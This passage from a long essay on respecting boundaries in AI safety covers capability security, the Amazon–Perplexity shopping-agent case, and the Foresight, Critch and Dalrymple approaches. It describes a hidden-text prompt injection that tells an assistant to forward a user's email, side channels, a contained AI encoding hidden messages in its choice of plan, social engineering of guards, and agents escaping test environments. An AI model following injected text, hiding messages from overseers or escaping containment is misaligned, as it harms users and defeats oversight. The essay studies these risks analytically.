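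With capabilities, the customer has to supply a reference to the output file instead of its name, and he has no reference to the billing file. The compiler uses his reference for the notes and its own for the statistics. Rajani, Garg and Rezk (2016) proved in *On access control, capabilities, their equivalence, and confused deputy attacks* that capability systems differ fundamentally from systems that check permissions against a list, and gave the first formal definition of what it means for a program to be free of confused deputy attacks. A capability system still relies partly on the programmer, since careless code might use the wrong one of two references it legitimately holds.

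Most online services still work more like Hardy's compiler. In a message to a World Wide Web Consortium mailing list, Alan Karp describes a service that checks who the user is and then fetches the user's files with its own credentials, so it needs permission to read any file that any user might ask for. *Security Like It's 1977* (2026), an article by the security company Semgrep, predicts that AI agents will multiply the problem.

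Suppose Ana's AI assistant can read her email, and she asks it to compare kettles. One shop's page contains hidden text that instructs the assistant to forward her letters to a stranger. The stranger has no access to her mailbox but the assistant does, so if it follows the text, it uses Ana's authority for the stranger's purpose. This would be a violation even though she opened every channel involved, because she never gave the stranger access. The capability solution is to give the assistant access to the shops' pages and not to the mailbox for that task. Giving it access to everything would be more convenient, but it would then have to keep track of whose instructions it is following. A language model receives Ana's request and the shop's page as one stretch of text, so nothing in the input forces it to keep them apart the way Hardy's two references do.

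### From objects to people

Duettmann likens this kind of programming to Critch's rule about channels opened from within, because an object carries out a request only through its own code. She compares this to consent. Because people and programs already cooperate this way, she has some hope that more advanced AI systems might too. She adds that a boundary lets the parties on each side improve independently, so people don't have to foresee how humans and AI systems will eventually deal with one another. They only need to set up initial conditions that let both renegotiate the boundary later.

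She leaves open how to extend Critch's formalism to boundary protocols such as spoken consent, administrator logins, and application programming interfaces (APIs), the fixed sets of requests that a program accepts from other programs.

Part of a login is easy to represent in Critch's terms. The password arrives at the passive boundary and changes the interior, so the system's decision rule responds differently to later messages. Before the login, the system refuses a request to delete a file, and after the login it deletes the file. But a thief who types the administrator's password has the same effect on the passive boundary as the administrator, and the measured infiltration is zero in both cases. To tell them apart, the model would have to include who is entitled to the password, which depends on arrangements between people outside the machine.

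When Ana gives consent by saying "yes", what she is agreeing to depends on the question, and her permission may expire after an hour or cover only one room. An API avoids most of this ambiguity because its designer has specified in advance what each request does.

That difference limits the comparison. A programmer decides what belongs inside an object, the machine enforces the decision, and two people who disagree about it can read the code. Nobody designed Ana, so people had to work out where her boundary runs, and they still disagree about her phone and her lane. A new object can also be reached only by the program that created it, whereas a newborn child is already exposed to air, noise and other people's hands. So a security designer can ask which channels to add, but for a person the question is usually which existing ones are objectionable.

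Software boundaries also leak in ways that their rules don't cover. For example, an object might hold a password of eight lower-case letters and reply only "right" or "wrong" to a guess. There are 26⁸ possible passwords, about 209 billion. If the code compares the letters one at a time and stops at the first mismatch, it replies slightly later when more of the opening letters are correct. By timing the replies, an attacker can find the letters in order, with at most 26 guesses for each and 208 in all, while sending only permitted messages and receiving only permitted replies. Security researchers call this kind of leak a side channel. Whether it counts as exfiltration under Critch's formula depends on whether the modeller includes the timing of replies in the active boundary.

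Leaks also run inward. On some memory chips, a program that reads one row of memory often enough can cause an electrical disturbance that changes data in the next row, which may belong to another program. This counts as infiltration because it changes the other program's interior without sending it a message, even though the attacker read only memory it was allowed to read. Critch's measure detects this attack better than the programming language's rules do, but it also registers harmless effects, such as one program slowing down another that shares its processor. Neither the rules nor the measure identifies exactly the crossings that people would object to.

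### Amazon, Perplexity and the shopper

Software boundaries are harder to place when the programs belong to people with different interests. Ana might ask an AI agent in her browser to log in to her Amazon account and buy a kettle, even though Amazon objects to the agent doing so. In *AI Agents and the CFAA*, Kerr (2026) asks whether the company that supplies the agent has then committed a federal hacking crime.

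The first major case involves Perplexity, a start-up whose browser, Comet, includes an optional agent called the Assistant. According to SCC Online's *AI assistant or user?* (2026), Amazon told Perplexity before Comet's release that Perplexity's AI products could not use its store. Perplexity launched Comet anyway and chose not to send a user-agent string announcing the Assistant, a line of text that would have let Amazon recognise and block the agent. Amazon sued in November 2025. Bloomberg Law's *Amazon Sues to Stop Perplexity From Using AI Tool to Buy Stuff* (2025) reports that Amazon accused Perplexity of computer fraud for not disclosing when Comet was shopping on a real person's behalf.

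The main statute is the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA), the US law against hacking. According to Cooley's *Ninth Circuit Rules on AI Agent ‘Access’ to Third-Party Websites Under CFAA* (2026), Amazon had to show that Perplexity intentionally accessed a protected computer without authorization or beyond its authorization, obtained information by doing so, and caused at least $5,000 of loss within a year.

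In March 2026, Judge Maxine Chesney ordered Perplexity to keep its agents out of Amazon's systems. She found that Perplexity probably lacked authorization because Amazon had refused it, even if the account holders had agreed. On this reasoning, Ana's permission covers only her side of the account. Bloomberg Law's *Judges Let Perplexity AI Shopping Bots Stay on Amazon for Now* (2026) reports that an appeals court paused the order within days, before it had any practical effect.

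On 4 August 2026, the Court of Appeals for the Ninth Circuit threw out the order. The judges relied on a Supreme Court ruling that accessing a computer means entering it or a particular part of it, and considered how the Assistant works. In *Amazon loses injunction blocking Perplexity's AI shopping agent*, Rijo (2026) explains that Comet runs on the shopper's own computer and fetches the page from Amazon as any browser does. The Assistant takes screenshots of what is already on the screen and sends them to Perplexity's servers, which send back instructions on where to go next but never contact Amazon's servers. The judges held that the Assistant is "a tool, not a person for statutory purposes", so it is the shopper who enters Amazon's computers.

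They also worried that Amazon's reading of the law could expose shoppers to criminal charges for helping Perplexity gain access. When a criminal statute is truly ambiguous, American courts resolve the doubt against liability. The claim under California's computer crime law failed for the same reason as the federal one.

The appeals court therefore decided only that Perplexity had probably not entered at all, and left open whether Ana's permission or Amazon's takes priority. *Ninth Circuit Lifts Restrictions on Agentic AI Accessing Amazon* (McCarthy, 2026) quotes the judges' statement that they were not establishing a new legal regime for AI agents. In comments printed with the article, Eric Goldman, who teaches internet law, quotes a footnote that leaves Amazon free to regulate access through its terms of service. Cooley adds that the result might change if a company controlled its agent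 more closely or if its servers contacted the website directly.

So the legal boundary depends on whose machines run the browser. If Perplexity ran the same browser on its own machines, Ana would get the same kettle and Amazon would have the same complaints, but Perplexity might be trespassing. This is a reasonable way to interpret a statute about breaking into computers, though it is a poor guide to which of the two permissions an AI ought to respect.

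In the object-capability view, anyone who holds a reference can relay messages for someone who doesn't. Amazon lets Ana in but wants to stop her from delegating, which is therefore close to impossible by technical means. Ana could read her screen aloud to a friend over the phone and click where he tells her to, and she and the Assistant do the same thing faster by exchanging screenshots and instructions. Amazon can detect and block particular agents, but a general ban has to take the form of a promise by the customer, and the dispute is now about that promise.

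MediaPost's *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity* (2026) reports that the appeals court refused in September to reconsider. Amazon then filed an amended complaint. *Amazon blocks Muse and takes Perplexity back to court* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the complaint accuses Perplexity of telling the appeals judges something that data from its own servers contradicted, and that it relies on contract law instead of hacking law. The August ruling applied only to the facts before the court at the time, so new evidence about how the Assistant works could still change the result. As of late September 2026, the case was back in the district court without a final judgment.

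Amazon had also just blocked Muse, an AI assistant from Meta, after Meta declined to remove Amazon from the assistant. *Amazon Blocked Meta's Muse, And Robots.txt Had Nothing To Say* (Manic, 2026) explains that Amazon invoked its conditions of use because Muse gave no name to list in robots.txt, the file where websites can name unwelcome automated visitors. TechSpot's *Amazon is blocking Meta's shopping AI agent* (2026) reports that Amazon plans to block agents from Google and OpenAI too.

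Amazon also says that Muse appears to capture and store customers' passwords. Meta says that the passwords go into secure storage, where the agent can use them without seeing them. That would encapsulate the password, but it falls well short of least authority, because an agent that can log in as Ana can also change her delivery address or cancel her other orders. It would be safer to give the agent permission only to buy one kettle for up to 40 euros, but only Amazon could issue that permission, so this approach needs Amazon's cooperation as well as Ana's.

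### Whose permission the agent needs

Each side has a plausible claim to decide. What Ana runs on her own computer seems to be her business, just as a blind customer's use of a screen reader is theirs. Amazon's spokesperson compared agents to food delivery apps, which have to respect a restaurant's decision not to take part. Goldman sees problems either way. If websites can turn any preference into a legal barrier, people may become liable by visiting a page without checking its terms. But websites need some power to exclude, at least to fend off attacks, and they will claim more of it than they need.

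The definition of a violation gives a partial answer. Amazon's servers admitted the Assistant through their own decision process, but Perplexity had withheld the one fact that Amazon had said would change the decision. This resembles the lie to Ana about her house, which got her signature without valid consent. So an AI that respects boundaries should identify itself to the site and do only what Ana has asked for. If it ordered a kettle at twice the price she had in mind, Amazon's acceptance of the order would not replace the permission she never gave.

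Once the agent has identified itself and Amazon has refused it, the AI must either leave or get round the refusal. Respecting boundaries suggests leaving, and Ana loses little by that if she can buy a kettle elsewhere. She loses more when the site is more important. If every large shop, bank and public office admitted only its own agent, Ana would have to deal with each of them through software that works for the other side, much as if she had no way down the lane. Mondaq reports Perplexity's view that Amazon sued to suppress a product that undermines its advertising. If that is right, a rule that agents must accept every refusal would mostly protect the strongest sites from competition.

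### Whether an AI system has a boundary of its own

Duettmann writes about respecting the boundaries of "human and AI entities", and the Foresight Institute's internal-logic test also protects an AI from secret changes. The Ninth Circuit judges called the Assistant a tool, but they were interpreting one word of a statute. A tool can still have a boundary that outsiders should not cross.

The simplest reason to leave a software system alone is that someone relies on it. If a shop tampered with Ana's assistant to make it favour the shop's kettles, the shop would wrong Ana, and we can explain why without a theory of the assistant's interests. In the same way, the haulage firm without staff keeps a claim to protection because pensioners and customers outside it rely on it.

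It is a much stronger claim that an AI has a boundary for its own sake, and it is hard even to say which part of the system would have it. The Assistant runs partly on Ana's laptop and partly on Perplexity's servers, and neither part works alone. A large model may also carry on thousands of conversations at once from the same stored numbers, called weights. The boundary could belong, for example, to the weights, a single conversation or the whole product. Encapsulation does not help to choose between them, because it keeps objects from reading one another's data but does not stop whoever controls the machine from copying or changing all of them.

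Developers do this constantly, because training an AI consists of changing its weights. If the AI's boundary applied to its developers, training, inspecting or correcting it without its agreement would be violations, and a target meant to keep people safe would forbid some of the main ways of finding and fixing a dangerous system. Even if the AI agreed to all this, as Critch's corrigible AI does when it opens its boundary to correction, its agreement would be weak evidence because developers would have trained it to agree. Ana's willingness to sell after two years with the companion program is weak evidence for a similar reason.

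The Foresight Institute's approach suggests a different reason. An AI with its own aims might have more cause to follow a general rule against force if the rule also protected the AI. That could matter for an AI that has lasting goals and considers how others treat it. This reason would not justify closing the AI to inspection from the start, because people would then find it harder to tell whether the AI was following the rule.

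For present systems, the defensible position is that outsiders should respect an AI's boundary for the sake of its users and owners, while the people responsible for the AI may cross it. Evidence that some AI could suffer would change what those people may do to it, as a child's interests limit what her father may do. It would not by itself show that they must leave the AI's interior alone, since a father may still hold his daughter back from a road.

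## Whether boundaries hold by the AI's restraint, by enforcement or by proof

The people responsible for an AI may be able to inspect and correct it, but Ana can't do that to the warehouse AI. If it has machines that could clear her plot overnight, she needs a reason to expect them to stay in the depot. The Foresight Institute's reason is that other parties would make sure the AI lost out if it sent them. Critch's work suggests that the AI might follow a norm against sending them even if nobody could stop it. Dalrymple's plan was to keep the AI in a container and carry out only its proposals that passed a check against a formal rule.

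### Enforcement by other powers

*«Boundaries/Membranes» and AI safety compilation* summarises Miller's view that the danger comes from gross imbalances of power and has little to do with artificial intelligence as such. He expects threats to persist and looks for safety in good defences. Foresight Institute's *Mark Miller*, the summary of a podcast with him, adds that dispersing power isn't enough and that institutions also need a structure like the separation of powers, in which each part can check the others.

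Enforcement can keep an AI within a boundary even if the AI isn't kind. The warehouse AI leaves its machines in the depot because, if it moved them onto the plot, a court would fine it more than the plot is worth, its bank would freeze its accounts, and other landowners would support both actions.

*Protecting agent boundaries* identifies three points where such defences can act. A sword can wound a cat only if the sword exists, it reaches the cat, and the cat fails to dodge or withstand it. People can therefore restrict swords, keep them away from cats (for instance by promising to punish anyone who uses one), or make cats harder to wound. Ana might have an AI assistant that filters out manipulative messages and another that negotiates for her, while the police use AI to predict and investigate crimes.

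A commenter worried that people would use these defences to attack, as they have with almost every weapon. The post's author agreed that this was a risk, but said encryption was an exception. A better cipher protects Ana's letters without helping her read anyone else's. The author thought that physical defence also wins when a large enough part of society coordinates. The commenter doubted this, because a solid shell protects its contents only up to a certain impact energy, and thought that only the threat of mutual destruction would last. Ana's house needs physical protection, so enforcing its boundary depends heavily on whether others coordinate.

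### Restraint as a norm

Foresight and Critch both want agents with different values to leave one another alone, and both expect them to settle on boundaries that every side can see. In the Foresight account, a boundary matters because it lets the party behind it refuse a deal. Critch treats boundaries as more basic than preferences. The difference matters most when an AI becomes too strong for anyone to punish. The Foresight account then offers a person no protection, but an AI that treated that person's boundary as a norm might still respect it.

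Critch conjectures that such norms could arise among very different living systems. In his 2022 plan for Encultured AI, a company he co-founded, he described principles for respecting boundaries as not unique to humans and simple enough to carry over to other species and to larger or smaller organisations. Part of the reason is that all sides can observe a boundary but must guess at each other's preferences.

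A small model shows why it could matter how easily others can recognise a boundary crossing. Suppose an agent gains 3 units by crossing a neighbour's boundary. If others recognise the crossing, they stop dealing with the agent, and it loses 1 unit in every later round. After each round there is an 80 per cent chance of another, so the expected loss is 0.8 + 0.8² + 0.8³ + … = 4 units. If others recognise the crossing with probability *q*, the agent loses 4*q* on average, and it does better by staying out when *q* is above 3/4. Walking through a fence is easy to recognise. If the norm instead required the agent to satisfy the neighbour's preferences, others would first have to find out what those were, and *q* could be much lower.

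In the model, the norm breaks down if the agent grows so strong that it loses only half a unit a round from other agents' refusal. It then has at most 2 units to lose, so it has no incentive to stay out even if everyone sees the crossing. This kind of norm therefore arises only among agents that need one another, which the Foresight account already requires. Restraint adds something to that account only if it outlasts the incentive that produced it, as parents' love for their children persists whether or not it helps spread their genes.

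*Acausal normalcy* extends the idea to agents that never meet. They can't punish one another, but each can ask what agents in general would expect of one another. It can guess that the others each have an inside to protect, though not what their fashions are. Critch thinks values about respecting boundaries are "probably pretty normal" in this imagined society, but says he can't give a complete account of which human values belong there. He also strongly suspects that AI systems wouldn't discover and obey such norms on their own, so the essay gives Ana little reason to rely on the norms.

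*Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma* proves a related result. The paper is linked in the notes to a 2025 discussion between Miller and Yudkowsky, which Lifeboat Foundation's *ASI Risks* reproduces. In a prisoner's dilemma, each of two players does better by defecting, whatever the other does, but both prefer mutual cooperation to mutual defection. The players in the paper are programs that can read each other's code. One program cooperates if it can prove that its opponent will cooperate with it, and otherwise defects.

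Two copies of this program cooperate with each other, even though each seems to be waiting for the other. This follows from Löb's theorem, a result in logic. If a system can prove "if this statement is provable, then it is true", it can prove the statement itself. Here the statement is that both programs cooperate. If it is provable, each program will find the proof and cooperate, which makes it true. By the theorem, the statement is therefore provable, so both programs cooperate.

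The result shows that cooperation needs neither shared values nor punishment when both sides can read each other's code. It doesn't show that such agents would settle on respect for boundaries, or that they would extend it to someone like Ana, whose code nobody can read. Critch's conjecture is unproved on both points. The conjecture also assumes that different observers find the same boundary, which Beck and Ramstead's simulations give reason to doubt.

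If an AI did hold the norm, people would have some chance of correcting its mistakes. In *«Boundaries», Part 3b*, Critch argues that a person's ability to decide whether to correct an AI has its own boundary, which the AI would violate by interfering with the person's perceptions, actions or thoughts. So if the warehouse AI misjudged where Ana's domain ends, it would still leave its developers free to notice and fix the error.

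### Proof before anyone acts

Dalrymple wanted protection that didn't depend on the AI's motives or on a balance of power. He published the Open Agency Architecture in December 2022. In *Alignment with Awakening*, a July 2026 interview on The Cognitive Revolution, he compares unsafe AI to uranium, which engineers put in a containment vessel so they can use it without having to make it harmless.

The method starts with people and AI systems writing a formal model of the relevant part of the world. Language models then help people state what they want in terms of that formal model. Most of these statements are prohibitions, which Dalrymple proposed writing as violations of Markov blankets, and a few describe the job to do. A very capable AI in a sealed container receives a task with a fixed time limit and returns a plan with a proof that the plan respects the prohibitions. A simpler program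 checks the proof, and people carry out the plan only if it passes, so the AI never has to value humans for their own sake.

Dalrymple's example of a question for the world model is whether someone can prove that the probability of three hurricanes at once is below 1 per cent. The model is not a simulator and is not expected to forecast the weather fifteen years ahead. A proof of this kind may be too long for any person to follow, but it rests on scientific assumptions that he thinks a very large group of scientists could just about audit. If one of those assumptions is false, the proof may guarantee nothing about the real world.

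For Ana, the rule might limit how much a plan raises the probability that a machine enters her plot without her permission:

P(entry if people carry out the plan) − P(entry if they do nothing) ≤ one in a million

In *Safeguarded AI* (2026), Ammann gives a limit of this general form, measured relative to doing nothing, as an example of a safety specification. Such limits have to cover all the AI's plans together. If each plan may add a one-in-a-million risk and the AI submits a million independent plans that each add that much, the chance of at least one uninvited entry is 1 − (1 − 10⁻⁶)^1,000,000, or about 63 per cent.

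An AI could also use a harmless-looking plan to send a message. Suppose it has to design a face mask, and 1,000 designs satisfy the specification equally well. Its choice among them can carry log₂ 1,000, or about 10 bits. A hundred such tasks could carry roughly 1,000 bits, enough for a sentence or two. To prevent this, Dalrymple proposes adding perhaps fifty tiebreakers, such as the smoothest shape and the most uniform curvature, until only one design is best. The AI can then choose only whether to answer.

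He estimates that tasks with unique answers produce between 5 and 12 per cent of GDP. Buying a house is probably not one of them, because the outcome depends on what Ana decides and how the buyer talks to her. Strict containment would therefore protect Ana mostly by keeping the AI from dealing with her. The AI could design the warehouse, but someone else would have to make the offer.

The rule about human boundaries is the least developed part. In *What does davidad want from «boundaries»?*, Dalrymple says he wants to formalise prohibitions on harming people, on disrespecting their autonomy and, most ambitiously, on excluding them from cooperation. He calls the single global clock in Critch's formalism "clearly inadequate" and would replace it with an ordering of which events can cause which. That might avoid some of the trouble with the poisoned cell, but it wouldn't determine who has permission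 to enter.

### The night-watchman

A proof about one AI's plans doesn't stop a different AI from bulldozing someone's house. In August 2022, Dalrymple proposed addressing this with a "night watchman", a single dominant AI that would guarantee everyone a baseline of security and do nothing else. He wrote that everyone could safely have their own AI only with the watchman in place, because it would keep them from going to war. The watchman would protect its citizens, who might include AI systems. In a later post, he added that it should defend the boundaries of aggressors too. He admitted that a single failure of the watchman could lose everything.

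He also sketched the watchman's goal as a formula. For each citizen *i*, let *bᵢ* be 0 if nobody violates *i*'s boundary, and negative otherwise. Let *rᵢ* be 0 if *i* has a baseline share of natural resources, and negative otherwise. The watchman would maximise the lowest of all these numbers. The resource term goes beyond boundaries and might help Ana if the gate across her lane cut her off from water.

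Taking the minimum keeps the watchman from ignoring Ana on the grounds that she is only one person. But suppose she is at −4, everyone else is at 0, and the watchman can rescue her only by lowering a million others to −3. Under the formula it should do so, because the minimum rises from −4 to −3. And if someone suffers a violation of −10 that nobody can undo, the minimum stays at −10 unless someone else falls lower, so the watchman gains nothing by preventing milder violations. Comparing the second-worst scores when the worst ones tie would solve this last problem but not the first.

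Nobody could make the watchman respect the boundaries it would enforce on everyone else, so people would have to rely on its restraint or on a proof of how it would behave. Neyman's superhuman peacekeeper has the same weakness.

### Safeguarded AI in 2026

Dalrymple took the proof approach to the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), which backs the Safeguarded AI programme with £59 million, according to ARIA's *Safeguarded AI*. The original plan, from early 2024, was to show that AI could do valuable work in safety-critical fields under mathematical guarantees. Its designers hoped this would build a consensus for deploying powerful AI only through a "gatekeeper" that checks what it does.

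In ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), Dalrymple explains why he cancelled the machine-learning part of the programme shortly before applications closed. Every leading model of the previous year had been more capable than he expected, so he thought most of the abilities he had planned to fund would soon arrive anyway. ARIA moved £18 million from that part to tools for writing and checking proofs. It later dropped a planned round of projects on physical systems, which had assumed that developers might not make high-risk AI openly available. ARIA concluded that this assumption had proved false.

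In the programme's revised thesis of May 2026, Ammann writes that timely international agreement on a gatekeeper has become less likely, so the programme, which runs until the end of 2027, now concentrates on making society more resilient, starting with cybersecurity. An encouraging precedent is HACMS, an American military research programme whose verified software withstood sustained attacks by testers on real systems, including a manned helicopter. Proofs have historically become much more laborious as systems grow, and Ammann hopes that AI agents will change this. Later in 2026, ARIA's *Funded projects* listed some of the theory projects as closed and others as active, with rolling funding open for cybersecurity work.

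The example applications in the revised thesis range from operating-system kernels to vaccine supply chains, and none is a formal rule about human boundaries. Ammann also lists as an open question how far the approach depends on AI systems being aligned and reliable. A proof can be checked without trusting the AI that wrote it, but an AI that worked badly or deceptively would be much less help in writing specifications.

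By July 2026 Dalrymple no longer expected everyone to use strict containment, though he still thought it was technically feasible. He told The Cognitive Revolution that China's effort to build its own advanced chipmaking equipment had made a general slowdown unworkable, whether or not the effort succeeds. He now expects some AI systems to go rogue and many others to be good, and wants the good ones to form a coalition against the rogue ones. The proof tools would let the coalition's members prove things to one another. He puts the risk of catastrophe below 5 per cent.

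This brings him much closer to Miller, since he now relies on many powers to contain a bad one. But Miller's argument is supposed to work whatever the AIs want, while Dalrymple's coalition works only if most of them want something good. In *Dialogue*, a debate with Gabriel Alfour, Dalrymple bases his hope that they will on how AI systems learn. He thinks the most efficient way for them to gain strategic ability involves learning nearly all human concepts, which makes it much easier to build a good agent than he once believed.

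### How the three answers compare

| | What must be true of the AI | What must be true of the world | If one party becomes far stronger than the rest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Enforcement (Foresight) | It responds to losses and can't get what it wants by force | Several comparable powers, secure computers and a willingness to act together | Nobody can punish it, so the protection ends |
| Restraint (Critch) | It keeps the norm when breaking it would pay, and draws boundaries roughly where people do | People can instil the norm or find reason to think it has arisen, and something stops AIs that lack it | People are safe from the strong party if its norm lasts |
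| Proof (Dalrymple) | It stays in its container, whatever its goals | The scientific model and the rule are sound, and everyone with dangerous AI uses the method | People are safe if the strong party is the contained one, but not if it is outside |

Only restraint could still protect Ana from an AI that is already free and too strong to resist, but it also depends most on something people can't easily verify. Enforcement is the easiest to test because people can already watch courts and security systems at work, though only against opponents of ordinary strength. The proof approach has held up best in theory, but the assumption that everyone would adopt it has so far failed.

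### Yudkowsky and Miller

Miller and Yudkowsky discussed enforcement at length in a four-hour recording, moderated by Peterson, that was in circulation in September 2025. According to Lifeboat Foundation, Yudkowsky wants an international treaty banning anyone from building a superintelligence. Miller thinks such a pause would make a singleton, one superintelligence without rivals, more likely, and he regards that as the greatest danger. Foresight Institute's *Eliezer Yudkowsky vs Mark Miller* describes them as sharing similar premises and long-term aims.

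The disagreement is partly about whether many powers can stay in balance. Suppose ten powers start with one unit of strength each, and one of them doubles in strength relative to the others every three months. After nine months it has 8 units to the others' combined 9, or 47 per cent of the total. After twelve it has 16 units, or 64 per cent, and the others can't outmatch it even together, so they have less than a year to notice, agree and act.

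Tests by the AI Security Institute, a UK government body, help Miller's case. The institute measured the cyberattack skills of leading models and found that recent open models, which anyone can download, performed like closed models released 4 to 7 months earlier. Through most of 2025 the gap was 6 to 10 months. But how much a gap matters depends on how fast capabilities grow. If they double every year, a six-month lead makes the leader about 1.4 times as capable as the follower. If they double every month, the same lead makes it 64 times as capable.

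A treaty would also need a balance of power, because states would have to watch one another and punish cheating, but it has the advantage that they would do this before any of them had a superintelligence. The worry about a singleton makes most sense if only some states and companies obey a ban, since a secret project might then face no rivals. Dalrymple is pessimistic about a general slowdown, which counts against Yudkowsky's treaty, but he allows that a major accident could change governments' minds, and he thinks the United States and China could still agree to restrict public access to the most capable models.

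Another key question is whether a balance of power among AIs would include people. According to its chapter headings, the recording spends about half an hour on human exclusion, negotiating leverage and coalition membership. Suppose three AIs and humanity control 1,000 units of resources, and any group with more than 500 can impose its will. If each AI has 300 units and humanity has 100, any two AIs have a majority, while one AI and humanity have only 400. Humanity then has a tenth of the resources but no bargaining power, because no coalition needs it to reach a majority.

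Now suppose the AIs have 320, 250 and 240 units, and humanity has 190. The strongest AI can win with any one partner, including humanity, and the other three parties can win together without it. Humanity is as useful to a coalition as the AIs with 250 and 240 units, and the Shapley value gives each of these three a sixth of the power. So weaker parties can do well in a balance, but their position depends on how strength is divided among the stronger ones, which they may be unable to influence.

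The AIs might also leave humans out because humans can't make the same kind of promise. In 2023 Dalrymple listed as a core problem of AI safety that humans cannot be full parties to a bargain over values between superintelligences, and Yudkowsky has made a similar argument. Programs that read each other's code can cooperate on the basis of a proof, but Ana has no code to show them. Dalrymple's coalition of good AIs has the same problem, so it matters a great deal that those AIs really are good.

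The Foresight account suggests a reply. If the AIs dispossess the humans today, the weakest AI may be next, so it has a reason to defend the general rule against force. This fails if the AIs can find a narrower rule that still protects all of them. "Leave alone anyone whose code we can read" is simple and visible to all of them, and it excludes Ana. It could become a Schelling point as easily as a rule that includes her.

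They also discussed whether secure systems would hold against a much cleverer attacker. The recording covers seL4, a small operating-system core with a mathematical proof that its code meets its specification, and Rowhammer, the attack through neighbouring rows of memory. A proof about the code assumes that memory keeps what the program stored there, and Rowhammer can make that assumption false even if the proof is correct.

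If a proof rests on a hundred such assumptions and each is 99.9 per cent likely to hold, the chance that all of them hold is about 90 per cent. A much cleverer attacker might find a false assumption that ordinary testers would miss. Defenders would have clever AI too, and could use it to check more of the hardware and remove assumptions one at a time. Much of this work remains to be done, since Foresight Institute's *Mark S. Miller, Agoric* describes the infrastructure that institutions rely on as extremely insecure.

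Dalrymple is more confident about containers. He thinks people could build ones that would hold a superintelligence for at least another 20 or 30 years, after which it might escape by exploiting new physics. Developers' current containers fall well short of this. The British Parliament's Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee reported in *Guardrails for growth* (2026) that AI agents had already broken out of test environments. Those escapes don't show how a fully verified container would perform.

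A cleverer attacker could also persuade someone to give it access without attacking the software. Dalrymple treats this as the harder half of the problem, and in his strict version nobody talks to the AI in the container. Miller's version can't adopt that rule, because a society of many AIs that trade with people depends on conversation. If the warehouse AI talks a police officer into giving it a password, it can get into the police computers even if their security proof is correct.

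## Whether respect for boundaries is easier to specify and to teach than shared values

An AI that can talk its way past every guard will respect a person's boundaries only if its own motives or habits hold it back. Supporters of boundaries think respect for them is a smaller target than good values, and therefore easier to specify and to teach. They argue that outsiders can observe boundaries but have to infer preferences, and that people who disagree about values can still agree about boundaries. They add that a rule against crossing boundaries mostly forbids actions, so an AI that is unsure can stop.

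### What outsiders can see

The warehouse AI can detect Ana's fence without knowing why she likes her garden. A rough count shows how much less information it might take to specify boundaries than values. Suppose five yes-or-no matters are open on her street, such as whether she paints her door and whether her neighbour keeps bees. They can turn out in 2⁵ = 32 ways. A complete account of what Ana wants ranks all 32 outcomes, and identifying her ranking among the 32! possible ones takes log₂ 32!, or about 118 bits. Specifying which of the two households controls each matter takes 5 bits.

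The saving is smaller if Ana's favourite answer to each question doesn't depend on the others, because 5 bits then describe her favourites too, though not which of them she would give up first. The count also starts from an agreed list of five matters, but people disagree about whether the lane belongs on Ana's list.

An outsider can't always see consent either. A camera in an operating theatre would show much the same thing whether or not the patient had agreed to the operation. Her consent, and whether she has since withdrawn it, are facts about her mind, just as her preferences are. She can settle both in a sentence, but she can state many of her preferences just as briefly. Boundaries still have the advantage that the AI needs her answer to only one question at a time and doesn't have to predict what she would want in every possible world.

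### What people agree on

People of different faiths who argue about almost everything else agree that strangers shouldn't walk into their bedrooms, because hardly anyone has a competing claim to be there. The agreement breaks down where claims compete. One woman thinks a tax takes what is hers without her consent, while her neighbour thinks a landowner did the same to the villagers by fencing off a field they had always crossed. Both believe in respecting boundaries, but before an AI can respect them, someone has to decide whether the tax and the fence are violations. That requires a view about what people owe one another, which is much of what the two neighbours disagree about.

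This is the most damaging objection to the argument from simplicity, because it applies before training begins. Supporters can reply that people have to make the choice only when they write the rule, whereas an AI with shared values makes such choices all the time. They can also limit the rule to boundaries that almost nobody disputes, such as those around the body and the inside of a home. Both replies seem right, but the narrower rule protects less, since it would cover Ana's house but not the lane.

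People may also agree on the words of a rule without seeing what follows from it. In *Deontology and safe artificial intelligence*, William D'Alessandro (2024) asks whether an AI would be safe if it followed deontology, the family of moral theories on which some acts are wrong even when they would do more good than harm. Many of these theories forbid seriously harming a person without her consent, a rule most people would accept. Some philosophers have concluded from this rule that having children is wrong, because every life contains serious harms and nobody can consent to coming into existence. D'Alessandro suspects that most people would take such a conclusion as evidence against their favourite theory, but he doesn't think we can rely on an AI to do the same.

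A rule about boundaries avoids this conclusion if only existing people can have a protected domain, because at conception there is nobody whose domain the parents could enter. But someone has to write that restriction into the rule, and the main reason to do so is a prior belief that having children is fine.

Even in small matters, people seem to agree too little about permission to support the argument that boundaries are easier to specify than shared values. Pochampally (2026), in *DelegationBench*, asked three computer-science students to judge 156 short scenarios in which an AI agent was about to do something for a user, such as deleting a file from a downloads folder. For each one, they chose whether the agent should act, ask permission, ask for a missing fact or refuse. All three agreed on 79 scenarios, only two agreed on 70, and all three differed on 7. Three students are a very small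 sample, and Pochampally didn't ask them about their values, on which they might have disagreed more.

### Whether stopping is safe

An AI that shares human values fails, at least a little, whenever it could help and doesn't. An AI that only has to stay out of other people's domains has an easier task, because it can hold off when it is unsure. If the warehouse AI can't tell who owns a plot, it can leave its machines in the depot until it finds out.

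Respect for boundaries is harder to specify once people depend on the AI. If it runs a home's heating, switching the heating off in January could burst the pipes, and a surgical robot that stops halfway through an operation may kill the patient. People handle such cases by looking at roles, so a doctor on duty must treat someone having a heart attack, though a passer-by may have no duty to. An AI would therefore need a list of the duties it has taken on as well as a list of boundaries, and someone would have to define what counts as doing nothing in each of its jobs.

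D'Alessandro also discusses an argument by the philosophers Andreas Mogensen and William MacAskill that some rules against harm forbid nearly everything. Suppose the AI sends a van down Ana's street, which delays a few people by a minute on their way home. Some of them then conceive at a slightly different moment and so have different children. The AI has helped to cause everything those children will suffer. It has also helped to cause their joys, but many deontologists give harm much more weight than benefit. If the van had stayed in the depot, other children would have suffered instead, but the AI would only have allowed that, which many deontologists consider less bad than causing it. On these views, the AI should do as little as possible.

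Charlotte Unruh replies that causing harm is no worse than allowing it if the act doesn't raise anyone's risk of harm beforehand, and D'Alessandro accepts this. Sending the van doesn't raise anyone's risk beforehand, so the AI may send it. Someone writing a rule about boundaries could also exclude influences this remote, but would then have to specify how remote an influence must be to be excluded.

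D'Alessandro expects people to replace a system that disregards many of their requests, so an AI that often stops out of caution may also lose users to a less cautious one.

### One break-in to prevent five

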